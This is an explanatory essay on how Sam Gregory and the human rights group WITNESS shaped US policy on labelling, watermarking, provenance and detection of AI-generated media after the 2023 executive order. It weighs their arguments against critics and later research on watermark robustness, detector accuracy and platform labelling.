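# Sam Gregory and WITNESS on US synthetic content policy after the 2023 AI executive order

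## The 2023 order, NIST's assignment and what WITNESS submitted

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. In section 4.5 he directed the Commerce Department to study how people could label, trace and detect media made with AI. The department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did most of the work. Sam Gregory, then executive director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, argued in Congress for shared standards for disclosing the use of AI, provided they protect the privacy of people who make media and do not leave viewers to work out alone what they are looking at. WITNESS made the same case to NIST. Gregory and WITNESS also wanted detection tools to reach the journalists and rights defenders who most need them.

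### Gregory and WITNESS

WITNESS helps people use video and technology to defend human rights. In *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, its staff members Castellanos and Santos (2026) describe more than three decades of work with people who film events such as the violent dispersal of a protest or the shelling of a residential building. Such footage is useful only if viewers believe it, so WITNESS took an early interest in deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, video or audio of people and events. Since 2018 it has run a programme called "Prepare, Don't Panic", with workshops for activists, journalists and fact-checkers in several regions. It also set up a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which fact-checkers can send suspicious material to forensic experts.

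WITNESS also belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a technical standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. WITNESS has helped shape the technology it comments on by serving in the coalition's technical working group and co-chairing its taskforce on threats and harms.

Gregory joined WITNESS in 2000 and spent most of the next two decades in senior posts there. WITNESS announced his appointment as executive director on 4 April 2023, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Sam Gregory finally in the lead at Witness* (2023), so he had held the job for less than seven months when Biden signed the order. He no longer holds it. WITNESS announced that he would step down on 28 August 2026, and in October 2026 it named Polly Fields, who has served on its board for seven years, as interim director.

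### What section 4.5 required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines synthetic content as information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". The definition covers text as well as images, video and audio, and it could include heavy edits made with ordinary software.

Section 4.5 laid out a chain of four tasks, and the deadline for each of the two sets of guidance ran from the completion of the task before it:

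- **The report.** Within 240 days of the order, which meant by 26 June 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to report to the White House budget office (the Office of Management and Budget, OMB) and to the president's national security adviser. The report was to identify existing standards, tools and practices, and possible new ones.
- **The guidance on tools.** Within 180 days of submitting the report, the Secretary, in coordination with OMB's director, had to develop guidance on existing tools and practices for authenticating digital content and detecting synthetic content.
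- **The guidance to agencies.** Within a further 180 days, OMB's director had to issue guidance to federal agencies on labelling and authenticating the content that they themselves produce or publish. The stated purpose was to strengthen public confidence in official government material.
- **The procurement step.** The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the government's purchasing rules, had to "consider amending" those rules to take the guidance into account. This step had no deadline.

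The report had six subjects: authenticating content and tracking its provenance; labelling synthetic content (for example, with watermarks); detecting synthetic content; preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people; testing software for all these purposes; and "auditing and maintaining" synthetic content. The order does not explain what "auditing and maintaining" means.

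If every office had used all its allotted time, the guidance on tools would have been due on 23 December 2024 and the guidance to agencies on 21 June 2025. The order was revoked between those two dates, on 20 January 2025.

Section 4.5 gave duties only to federal offices and did not require any company to label, watermark or trace anything. Section 4.2 did bind companies, relying on the Defense Production Act to direct Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs and safety tests. Section 4.5 could have led to a binding rule for companies only through the purchasing regulations, and that rule would have applied only to firms that sell to the government. Biden promised more in the order's opening principles, namely labelling and provenance mechanisms that would let Americans determine whether content comes from AI.

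Section 4.5 of the order assigns the report to the Secretary of Commerce and mentions NIST only later, as the channel through which OMB would consult the Secretary. NIST's *Synthetic Content* (2023), a web page on the assignment, describes the agency as contributing to the Secretary's report. NIST would gather material from a public working group on generative AI and from written responses, then publish a draft for comment. The result would inform what the Secretary sent to the White House. NIST (2023) issued its request for information on 21 December, and WITNESS responded six weeks later. NIST published the draft, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), on 29 April.

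### The technical methods, followed through one image

In its answer to NIST, *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), WITNESS complained of "significant and unhelpful confusion" over the field's terms and asked for a common set. It took its own definitions from a glossary by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that develops guidelines for AI companies and media organisations. WITNESS had taken part in the workshops behind that glossary.

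Suppose that someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded street, and that the picture ends up on a stranger's phone.

The company that runs the generator can mark the picture as the software makes it. A visible watermark, such as a logo or the words "made with AI" in a corner, can be read without special equipment, but anyone can crop it out. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern of pixel changes too small to see, which only detector software can find. Invisible watermarks increasingly survive cropping, filters and compression, but when WITNESS wrote in early 2024 they did not yet work across companies' systems, so a social network might not recognise a mark left by another firm's generator.

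The company can also attach metadata, a record that travels with the file and may state which model made the picture and when. Anyone can rewrite an unsigned record, but if the company signs it cryptographically, as in the C2PA's method, a later change breaks the signature and reveals the tampering. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own entries, so the record might show that a model generated the picture and that someone then cropped and brightened it. A camera can begin the same sort of record for a real photograph. Signed metadata therefore also affects people who film real events, which is the source of much of WITNESS's concern about privacy.

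Fingerprinting does not change the picture. The company computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and stores it in a database so that others can later check copies against it. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash can still match a file after small changes, but the match is probable rather than certain. YouTube already uses hashing to find copyrighted material, and other services use it to recognise known images of child abuse.

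The user then posts the picture of the flooded street to a social network. If the network strips the metadata on upload, a fingerprint may still connect the picture to its stored record. The stranger will learn this only if the network looks for the marks and displays a notice. Specialists use "direct disclosure" for a notice that the viewer can perceive and "indirect disclosure" for information that only a machine can read.

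A picture may have no marks to find, either because the generator never added them or because someone removed them. The remaining option is detection software, which examines the picture itself and estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered it. Unlike watermarks, metadata and fingerprints, detection does not depend on someone having acted earlier, but interpreting the estimate often takes an expert.

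The order's definition of watermarking blurs some of these distinctions. It covers any embedding of information that is "typically difficult to remove" in AI output, and does not separate visible marks from invisible ones. WITNESS also changed how it classified watermarking, from a direct form of disclosure in July 2023, when it followed an earlier Partnership on AI framework, to an indirect one by February 2024.

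### The submissions and the testimony

WITNESS's *Policy submissions & advisory opinions*, a running list on its website, includes five papers to US federal bodies on these subjects. Gregory also gave written testimony to Congress twice in autumn 2023, first to a Senate subcommittee in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and then, nine days after the order, to a House subcommittee in *Advances in Deepfake Technology*.

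| Date | Addressed to | Whose words | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | WITNESS | Accountability for AI, with watermarks, labels and provenance as examples |
| 7 July 2023 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | WITNESS | Human rights standards in the design and use of generative AI |
| 31 July 2023 | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | WITNESS | Benefits and risks of generative AI |
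| 12 September 2023 | Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection | **Gregory** | Transparency about AI's role in media |
| 8 November 2023 | House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity | **Gregory** | Advances in deepfakes, and responses to them |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST, on its assignments under the order | WITNESS | Risks of disclosure methods, and limits of detection |
| 30 May 2025 | NIST, on its "Zero Drafts" standards project | WITNESS | How to evaluate detection tools |

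The authorship column marks a real difference, but a smaller one than it may seem. Gregory testified in the first person but as WITNESS's director, and he often reported what the organisation had found. The PCAST and NIST papers state WITNESS's positions and list him as a contact, along with Raquel Vazquez Llorente, its head of law and policy on technology. Gregory noted that his House testimony drew on his Senate testimony, and whole passages of the House testimony reappear almost unchanged in WITNESS's NIST paper three months later. Agreement between Gregory and WITNESS is therefore best counted as one position stated in two capacities.

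Four of the seven documents are older than the order, and much of WITNESS's position is already in the PCAST paper. In it, WITNESS (2023) assigned responsibility to everyone who builds models, sells tools, or creates or distributes synthetic media. (The later documents add people who use such media privately.) It held that neither watermarks nor provenance records should contain anything that could reveal a person's identity, a concern it dated to 2019, and it warned that governments could demand such data for surveillance. It wanted people to be able to opt in or out of provenance tools, and it did not want a watermark to be taken as a sign that content is untrustworthy, or its absence as a sign that content is sound. On detection, WITNESS reported that members of the public had in several cases increased doubt about real footage by running it through online tools. It asked for more research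 and for tools that the people who most need them can use. It added that most of the cases fact-checkers brought to its Rapid Response Force involved simple edits or real material in a false context, for which it wanted better reverse image and video search.

Six weeks later, before the Senate subcommittee, Gregory was more specific about where opting in should apply. He supported standardised disclosure for content made with AI, but still wanted tools that track the provenance of other media to be opt-in. He also asked Congress to require that every disclosure method exclude personal data by default, and to pass a comprehensive privacy law.

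Like these requests, section 4.5 covers provenance, labelling and detection, but it does not cover personal data in provenance records, opting in, or who should get detection tools. The order's general principles did include privacy, and agencies had to follow them where appropriate, so NIST was free to address personal data.

NIST accepted comments on its draft until 2 June 2024. WITNESS is not included in NIST's published list of commenters, but the C2PA and the Partnership on AI are, and WITNESS takes part in the work of both. Their comments, which arrived on 31 May and 2 June respectively, are not evidence of WITNESS's own view of the draft; Gregory had told the House subcommittee that he did not speak for the C2PA. WITNESS's recorded contribution at this stage is the February paper. NIST (2024) stated in its notice inviting comments that responses to the earlier request had informed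 the draft, but did not single out any respondent.

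## What Gregory and WITNESS asked for on labelling and detection

Gregory and WITNESS set out their position most fully in Gregory's written testimony to the House subcommittee and in the paper WITNESS sent to NIST in February 2024. Gregory cited section 4.5 of the executive order with approval. He told Congress that disclosure would need durable, machine-readable standards shared across companies, and that the order proposed research towards them.

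WITNESS reused passages from Gregory's testimony and added material suited to a standards agency. It named the data fields a disclosure record should and should not contain, asked NIST to set up a task force on privacy and on media that mixes human and AI work, and warned that the people who write technical standards consult human rights groups too little. It also described what it had learned from nearly 30 suspected deepfakes. It left out Gregory's requests for legislation and his estimate of how accurate detection tools can be.

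### Who has to disclose

Gregory thought it unreasonable to expect people to spot realistic fakes by eye or ear, because advice such as counting fingers relies on faults that developers soon fix. He also thought ordinary people should not have to keep up with every company's watermark and run a separate tool for each.

He therefore wanted everyone between the model and the viewer to share the work, which WITNESS calls pipeline responsibility. Gregory listed the same groups as WITNESS's PCAST paper and added private users, but his recommendations on accountability named only the technology companies that build models, make software and apps, or run platforms. These companies depend on one another, because a generator's mark is useless if the platform never checks for it.

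Gregory shared WITNESS's earlier view that a label is not an accusation, since most people who make synthetic media mean no harm. In his spoken testimony, he asked for a federal law rather than labels to address sexual deepfakes, pointing out that these images do harm whether or not the viewer knows they are fake.

### "How", not "who"

Both documents set the same three conditions for a disclosure system. It must protect privacy, and it must let people opt in or out in a "modular" way, depending on the type of media and metadata, so that someone could record their editing program but not their location. It must also avoid designs that authoritarian governments could easily weaponize. This third condition goes further than the first because a government can require information that a technical standard makes optional.

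Gregory's privacy condition was that viewers need to know how a piece of media was made, not who made it. When Representative Eric Burlison asked how to authenticate content without creating a surveillance state, Gregory gave the example of a political satirist. He said the public should be able to learn that an AI tool made or altered the satirist's video without learning who the satirist was.

WITNESS translated the phrase into data fields for NIST. It considered the software, the model and the version helpful, and "potentially" the date and time, but considered the maker's identity and country unnecessary. The record for an AI picture of a flooded street could contain the generator's name, the model's version number and perhaps "2 February 2024, 14:05", but no account name or location. Even this record might not be fully anonymous, because a company that logs its users' requests, or a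 government with access to those logs, could match the model and the exact minute to an account. Neither document deals with this way of identifying the maker.

Compulsory identifying data already had some support in Washington. At the House hearing, Representative William Timmons asked whether Congress could require an IP address, a location and a time stamp on AI-altered video, and make it illegal to create such images without them. Another witness, Mounir Ibrahim of the authentication company Truepic, described software that binds the time, date and location into a photograph as a phone takes it. Truepic's partners had used its technology to document war damage in Ukraine, where a verified location makes the evidence stronger. But location data may also help the police find someone who films a protest, so WITNESS wants the person filming to decide whether to include it.

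### Where the duty ends

Gregory accepted that the law could require disclosure of AI content in "certain very specific cases". Three months later, WITNESS used the slightly less restrictive phrase "certain cases", referring in particular to signed metadata. Neither document lists the cases, although both give election advertising as an example of where visible labels can be useful. Three weeks before the House hearing, Gregory and Vazquez Llorente (2023), in *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI*, had warned legislators against imposing any blanket requirement without thinking it through carefully.

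Gregory and WITNESS still wanted provenance tools to be opt-in for media made without AI. Camera footage carries a different risk because its record can reveal where someone was and when, while the record attached to an AI image mainly describes a tool. In their view, people must also be able to redact. WITNESS objected to histories that nobody can alter, such as entries on a blockchain, because they may prevent someone from blurring a face that needs protection. It drew a parallel with social networks' "real name" policies, which had shown how many people, including survivors of domestic violence, need anonymity.

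The rule is harder to apply to a file that is part camera footage and part AI-generated. Suppose a woman films a police charge on her phone, trims the video, blurs two faces, and uses an AI tool to add a synthetic voice reading a translation of what the officers shouted. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente would limit the duty to embed watermarks or metadata to the AI generator, which gives the following division.

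| Step | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| Filming | Only what she chooses to include |
| Trimming | Only what she chooses to include |
| Blurring the faces | Only what she chooses to include; the original faces need not survive |
| Adding the AI voice | Possibly a compulsory entry with the tool, model and version |

The division is clear for each step alone, but the steps share one file. As Gregory and Vazquez Llorente pointed out, a notice that only discloses the presence of AI may not help much if AI changed just the sound or one part of the picture. A useful notice would have to tell viewers that the AI is confined to the soundtrack, which also gives them information about the camera footage. If she crops the video after adding the voice, the signature on the AI entry no longer matches the file unless her editing program adds another entry. To keep the compulsory entry valid,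 she may therefore have to record the crop, which WITNESS wanted to be optional.

Software that follows a moving face often uses AI, so on a literal reading, blurring faces to protect people in a video could also fall into the compulsory category. WITNESS told NIST that most of the audiovisual content people create and consume already involves AI (in November, Gregory had said that it would). If so, very little media remains "outside of AI-based tools", and the voluntary category that WITNESS wanted to protect is nearly empty.

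One fix would be to require disclosure only where AI changes what a reasonable viewer would understand, a test that Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy had proposed in their AI Labeling Act of July 2023. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente praised parts of that bill but doubted the test because visible labels are easy to remove. In practice, users would decide whether their edits were material, while developers carried the liability. Cautious companies might respond by blocking uses such as political satire.

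WITNESS did not settle how to balance disclosure with rights such as privacy. It encouraged NIST to create a task force to study that balance and how human-made and AI-made content intersect. The request was sensible because the problem is as much about how the record is designed as about the law.

### Credentials as a signal

Even a complete and valid record shows only where a file came from and how people edited it. Gregory wrote that provenance "does not prove truth" and gave two examples. A citizen journalist may film a real event without credentials because using them would be dangerous or the phone does not support them. A foreign state broadcaster may sign everything it airs, which could establish that its footage is unaltered but not that its journalism is reliable. Gregory warned against an "implied truth" effect for those who use the technology and an "implied falsehood" effect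 for those who do not.

At the hearing, Timmons defended the second effect, suggesting that a video without the expected metadata could count as malicious. He asked whether AI could find and delete such videos automatically. David Doermann, a computer scientist who had managed media forensics research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, replied that it could, but that people can also forge this kind of data.

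A more serious objection to Gregory's view is that distrust of unsigned footage may become reasonable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how a viewer would estimate the chance that a recording is genuine. Once most genuine recordings are signed, the lack of a signature becomes evidence that a recording is fake. Suppose 950 recordings are genuine and 50 are fake. If none are signed, an unsigned recording has a 5% chance of being fake. If the makers of 850 genuine recordings start to sign, 100 genuine recordings and 50 fakes remain unsigned, and the chance rises to one in three. The citizen journalist's unsigned footage is then much easier to dismiss, even though she has done nothing different.

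Viewers could correct for this if they knew that people who film under hostile governments rarely sign their footage, but an automatic filter on a social network probably would not. Keeping provenance voluntary therefore spares the journalist from having to identify herself, but does not protect her from the effects of other people's choices.

### How a detector can increase doubt

When there is no record to read, people turn to detection tools. Gregory called these tools necessary but flawed. Many work on one technique for making fakes and fail on others, and some need samples of the particular person's voice or face. He tried one for his talk *When AI Can Fake Reality, Who Can You Trust?*, which he gave at a TED conference that November. The tool correctly flagged a famous AI picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket, but it classified a picture of an Easter bunny that he had made with AI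 as human work.

Gregory told the House that even in the best case, with several techniques combined, detection was unlikely to be more than 85 to 90% accurate. This was a rough 2023 estimate. In his TED talk he put the range at 85 to 95%, and Doermann's figure at the hearing was "85 percent maybe".

Later tests on fakes taken from real circulation are broadly consistent with Gregory's pessimism. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) is a benchmark of media that circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. It measures detectors by AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. For open-source tools, this score was 45 to 50% lower than on older academic tests. Commercial tools did better but fell short of human forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, as Miyachi and Uys (2026) note in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025)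 tested commercial tools on political deepfakes from social media and found that they performed significantly worse on videos than on images.

A detection tool that is right 90% of the time can still mislead people more often than it helps them. If 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, and the tool is right about 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine clips, it flags 45 fakes and 95 genuine clips. About two thirds of its warnings are therefore wrong. Anyone who wants to discredit one of those 95 genuine clips can share a screenshot of the tool's warning.

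This problem doesn't show in the headline figure, since a "detector" that called every clip genuine would score 95% on the same set. The reverse is true in *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), where the test set has 79 fake and 21 real images, so a tool that called everything fake would score 79%. Doermann told the subcommittee that false alarms would be almost prohibitive for large platforms even at 99.9% accuracy. At that rate, ten million genuine uploads would produce 10,000 false flags.

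Makers can set a tool to raise fewer false alarms, but it then misses more fakes. Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, report that their general video model catches 24% of the fakes in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* when allowed to flag only 1% of genuine videos. At those rates, the model would catch about 12 of the fakes in the 1,000 clips above, miss 38 and flag nine or ten genuine clips.

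This arithmetic bears on the "liar's dividend", the advantage gained by dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated. WITNESS told NIST that public use of detection tools had helped people to do this. But the tactic does not always work. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a case from Sudan in which a man named Ardol claimed on Twitter that an authentic recording of him was AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the claim, partly because they thought AI could not yet generate the recording's inside jokes and local jargon.

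### Who should have the tools

Despite these failures, Gregory and WITNESS wanted detection tools to reach journalists, fact-checkers, rights defenders and election officials, together with the skills to use them. They called the present shortfall a gap in "detection equity". They did not argue that everyone should have the tools, and in his TED talk Gregory gave a security reason for limiting access: if anyone can use a detector, forgers can test their work against it until it passes.

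A detection tool's flags are also more likely to be right when trained users run it on a narrower set of clips. If fact-checkers have already picked out 100 suspicious clips and half are fake, the same 90% tool flags 45 fakes and only five genuine clips. The advantage is smaller if only 20 of the 100 are fake, because the tool then flags 18 fakes and eight genuine clips. This second case may be closer to WITNESS's experience, since Gregory told the House that incidents of the liar's dividend were the most common in its work on deepfake claims.

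*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 AI detectors. The people did better on both sets of videos, and their lead was larger on everyday scenes the researchers had filmed on mobile phones. Human judgement therefore matters most for the kind of footage WITNESS cares about. Gregory was probably right that viewers cannot reliably spot fakes, but many automatic tools would be a poor substitute for human viewers.

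### What the Rapid Response Force found

WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. By its pilot year the Force had 15 teams with about 40 specialists, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

One early case shows how much work it can take to check a single clip. In April 2023 an opposition politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released two recordings in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to criticise his own party. Thiagarajan called the first "machine-generated" and disputed the second as well. For Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), the Force arranged three independent analyses. All three teams judged the second clip, 56 seconds of fairly clear sound, to be authentic. They disagreed about the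 first, which was 26 seconds long and noisy. One company called it very likely fake, and another could not decide. Researchers at the University of Naples, who had collected 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's genuine speech for comparison, found that the opening matched his voice but the match then weakened, possibly because of the noise.

Thiagarajan's denial was therefore wrong about one clip, and its accuracy about the other remained unresolved. A local newsroom without access to the Force would have had little chance of establishing even that.

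Audio made up a growing share of the nearly 30 cases that WITNESS reported to NIST, and it was harder to analyse than other material. Experts sometimes had to train a model on authentic recordings of the speaker before they could begin, and most existing models were trained mainly on English. GIJN described four of the six cases that the Force investigated in depth during the pilot as "audio fakes", though "suspected fakes" would probably be more accurate. Of the three audio cases in Gregory's TED talk, experts found the one from Sudan authentic and the one from India at least partly real, and could not reach a conclusion about the one from West Africa.

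Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that missing training data still limited the Force's tools on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. They also describe a false alarm of the kind that worried Gregory. A tool flagged a video used as evidence against protesters in Georgia because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a detail. Human experts recognised these as ordinary edits.

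As in its PCAST paper, WITNESS told NIST that many of the Force's cases were crude edits or miscaptioned material, and it added that it had not escalated these. This fits Gregory's remark about the liar's dividend if he meant only the escalated cases, but neither document gives a count. A deepfake detector is the wrong tool for crude edits and miscaptioned material. If someone presents a real video of an old flood as yesterday's, the detector may correctly find no AI, and a viewer may take that result as confirmation of the caption.

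WITNESS again asked for reverse video search, which would let someone submit a clip and find where it first appeared and how people had since edited it. Reverse image search existed, but companies had built the more accessible tools largely for shopping and copyright protection. Video had no widely accessible equivalent. WITNESS also asked companies to let people search several platforms at once, because clips spread from one to another.

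## Whether marks that can be removed are worth standardising

In the week that Biden signed the order, critics of section 4.5 objected that a standard for watermarks might achieve little because people can remove them. Gregory agreed that people would remove them but still thought the work worth doing. Kelly quoted both Gregory and Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who thought that no reliable solution could exist, in *Watermarks aren't the silver bullet for AI misinformation* (The Verge, 31 October 2023).

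### The case for common marks

The White House said in an announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *President Biden's AI executive order has 'dangerous limitations'*, that federal agencies would authenticate their own messages to the public and so "set an example for the private sector". Marks are most likely to work on official content, because an agency wants the public to recognise its messages and has no reason to remove the marks.

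An administration official told reporters that the White House planned to work with the C2PA. TRAILS's *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*, a reprint from MIT Technology Review, quotes a spokesperson for the coalition calling its credentials "ready for adoption today". The practical argument for a shared format is that a picture may pass from a camera to an editing program and then to a social network, and it can keep a single history only if all three can read and add to the same record.

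Digimarc (2023) also fully supported the order and welcomed its "clear direction" on watermarking. The company sells digital watermarks, so it stood to gain. As a precedent, it could cite its own technology, which it says has helped to deter currency counterfeiting for more than 20 years. A banknote's security features can be worth having even if a skilled counterfeiter can copy them. But central banks control every genuine banknote, whereas anyone can make an image with a tool that adds no mark.

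### What the critics said

Earlier that October, Feizi's group had published results showing that it had broken every watermarking method it tried and had also added false marks to images that AI had not made. Feizi told MIT Technology Review that watermarks provide "basically zero information". Forgery is a more serious problem than removal because it misleads people rather than only withholding information. Feizi gave the example of a message written by adversaries that carries a hidden White House watermark.

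Taken literally, that claim is too strong. A mark would carry no information only if it appeared as often on genuine images as on AI images. If 210 of 500 AI images have a mark, forgers would have to put it on 210 of 500 genuine images to make it worthless. Feizi also had not studied signed records like the C2PA's, which should be harder to forge because the forger needs a signing key, so his result applied to only part of what section 4.5 covered.

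Renée DiResta, who managed technical research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, called themselves strong proponents of watermarking but thought that the order "overemphasizes technical solutions" (*White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, 2023). Many of the worst harms, such as sexual images of children, come from open-source models, and people who misuse those models will not add watermarks. If social networks rely on marks, unmarked fakes may look legitimate. DiResta and Willner also criticised the order for leaving out public education, which they considered the most important defence.

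Reality Defender's *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order* (2023) focused on who would run the system. The large technology companies that developed provenance marks also profit from AI content, and Reality Defender doubted they would build effective tools to police themselves. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, told Fox Business that relying on marks was like building locks and expecting criminals to follow the rules. Reality Defender wanted the government to prioritise detection, which the company sells. Its objection could still be right, but detection has the error rates and false alarms that worried Gregory.

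### Gregory's answer

Gregory told The Verge that authenticating AI content at scale would take a "suite of approaches". He did not expect them to "work 100 percent" and thought malicious actors and accidents would break them. He proposed judging them as "a kind of harm reduction". The term comes from public health, where a needle exchange can be worthwhile because it prevents infections, even though it does not end drug use.

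Gregory and Feizi agreed that marks would fail against some people, but they judged success differently. Feizi asked whether a system could be reliable when someone is trying to defeat it, while Gregory asked whether it would reduce total harm, after counting any harm the system itself caused.

As an example of such harm, he said in the same interview that satirists who mock an authoritarian government could be in danger if the metadata in their work identifies them. Making marks more durable increases this risk, because a satirist may be able to remove a fragile mark but not a durable one. The more durable a mark is, the more important it is that it contains nothing about the person.

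### Deliberate removal and ordinary loss

The Maryland group tested the watermarks of 2023. Newer designs withstand ordinary processing better. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 invisible watermarks against 34 kinds of distortion and attack. Many of the newer ones survived moderate compression, blurring, brightness changes and small crops, but none survived every test. The strongest attacks left almost no trace of most marks that software had added to a finished image. Some marks that a generator builds in while making the image held up much better.

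Abud and colleagues also compared 24 of the add-on watermarks on five sets of images, with the detectors set to flag no more than about one unmarked image in 10,000. On average, the detectors found 59% of the marks in the smallest images and 72.5% in the largest. These averages count a sophisticated attack the same as routine compression, so they do not show how many marks would survive on a social network. The results on ordinary processing are a better guide to that and support Gregory's position, while the results on deliberate attacks support Feizi's.

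Microsoft, which co-founded the C2PA, reached a similar conclusion in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). Young, Vaughan and colleagues found no foolproof method and expected the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. They recommended combining a signed record with an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy, so that the record can still be found if a social network strips it.

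This is close to a technical version of Gregory's suite of approaches, but it has limits. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results a checker might get from the three methods, and only 20 justified high confidence. For example, an edited copy may still have a readable watermark but no longer match the stored record.

Signed records have also turned out to be weaker than they seemed in 2023. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the C2PA's specifications do not meet their own security goals. They considered provenance signals a useful partial step but advised against relying on the C2PA for journalism or legal evidence, two of the uses that matter most to WITNESS. Feizi's doubts therefore apply, at least for now, to signed records as well, although he had not examined them.

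Some provenance records fail without any attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the C2PA's checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. The White House's case for using these records was strongest for official content such as this image.

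Ordinary posting on social networks removes far more marks. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told users that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to see.

Larger audits found the same weakness as the single-video test. The news site Indicator put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, published in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

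Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Part of the cause is a lack of common standards. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a widely used metadata format, explains in *AI disclosure on social media* that Meta's generator used a field from that format to declare its images as AI-made. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read the field. This supports the case for common marks. It also supports Reality Defender's doubts about the companies, because Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee but did not appear to attach the coalition's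 records to these images.

### What a missing mark tells a viewer

Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 images, half of them AI-made, and 210 of the AI images still carry a mark. Of the 790 unmarked images, 290 (37%) are AI-made. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 50% to 37%. This is weak evidence that the image is genuine, and a viewer who treats it as proof will be wrong about 290 images.

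The chance depends on how many marks reach the viewer and how many genuine images carry signed records. The table applies the platform results from March 2026 to the same 1,000 images, then adds a case in which photographers sign 300 of the 500 genuine ones.

| AI images with a visible mark or label | Genuine images with a signed record | Images with neither | Share of these that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
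| 210 | 0 | 790 | 37% |
| 335 (the rate on LinkedIn and Pinterest) | 0 | 665 | 25% |
| 71 (the rate on Instagram) | 0 | 929 | 46% |
| 210 | 300 | 490 | 59% |

Signatures on genuine images cast suspicion on unsigned ones, as in the citizen journalist's case, while marks on AI images make unmarked ones look more genuine. The order promoted both. DiResta and Willner expected the combination to be confusing and "deeply corrosive to public trust", and the arithmetic supports them, because an image with neither can deserve more trust or less depending on adoption rates that viewers don't know.

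*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends treating the origin of an image without credentials as unresolved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise calls a C2PA record "silent when absent". A missing record does change the odds, so this is not quite right statistically. It is still a sensible rule for viewers and courts, because the change is little help in judging any one picture.

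WITNESS argued in *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) that much content will never have traceable provenance, because it predates the technology, comes from open-source tools, or comes from people who cannot safely use credentials. It did not want anyone to discredit such content automatically.

An experiment in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that viewers draw conclusions from missing labels. The 1,354 participants, from the United States and the European Union, each saw 24 social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images.

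Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The benefit is the sort of harm reduction Gregory had in mind, but it is small. If every AI image had a label, people would reject about 28 more of every 1,000 false claims of this kind. If platforms labelled only a third of the images, as in Indicator's first audit, the gain would fall to about nine.

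In the experiment, posts that paired real pictures with false captions became more believable when other posts had labels. WITNESS knows such posts well from its Rapid Response Force. DiResta and Willner had worried about unmarked AI images, but labels can also lend credibility to false claims about ordinary photographs.

### Whether technical work displaces other remedies

DiResta and Willner wanted the public to learn critical thinking and to be "reflexively skeptical" of outlandish claims. But participants in every group of the labelling experiment already leaned towards disbelief, so they rejected many true claims along with the false ones. Footage of an atrocity may well seem outlandish, and those responsible could dismiss it more easily if the public were reflexively sceptical. Education would have to cover how to check a claim as well as how to doubt it.

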